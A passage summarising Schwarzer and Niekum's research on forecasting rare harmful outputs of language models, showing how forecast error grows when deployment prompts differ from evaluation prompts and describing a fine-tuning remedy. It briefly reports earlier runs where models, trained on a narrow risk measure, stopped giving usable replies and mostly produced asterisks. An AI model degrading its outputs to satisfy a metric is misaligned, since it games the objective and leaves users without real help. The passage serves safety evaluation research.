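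The error grows if users' prompts differ from the evaluator's. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew evaluation prompts only from the mildest group and deployment prompts from the others, the typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Checking that the two sets of prompts are similar overall does little to prevent this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount at the one-in-N level, because two prompts in every N are enough to determine the maximum.

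Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error on training prompts, so that the riskiest prompts fall closer to the line. A version designed to alter the model as little as possible cut the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. In earlier runs, which trained on a narrow measure of risk, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks.
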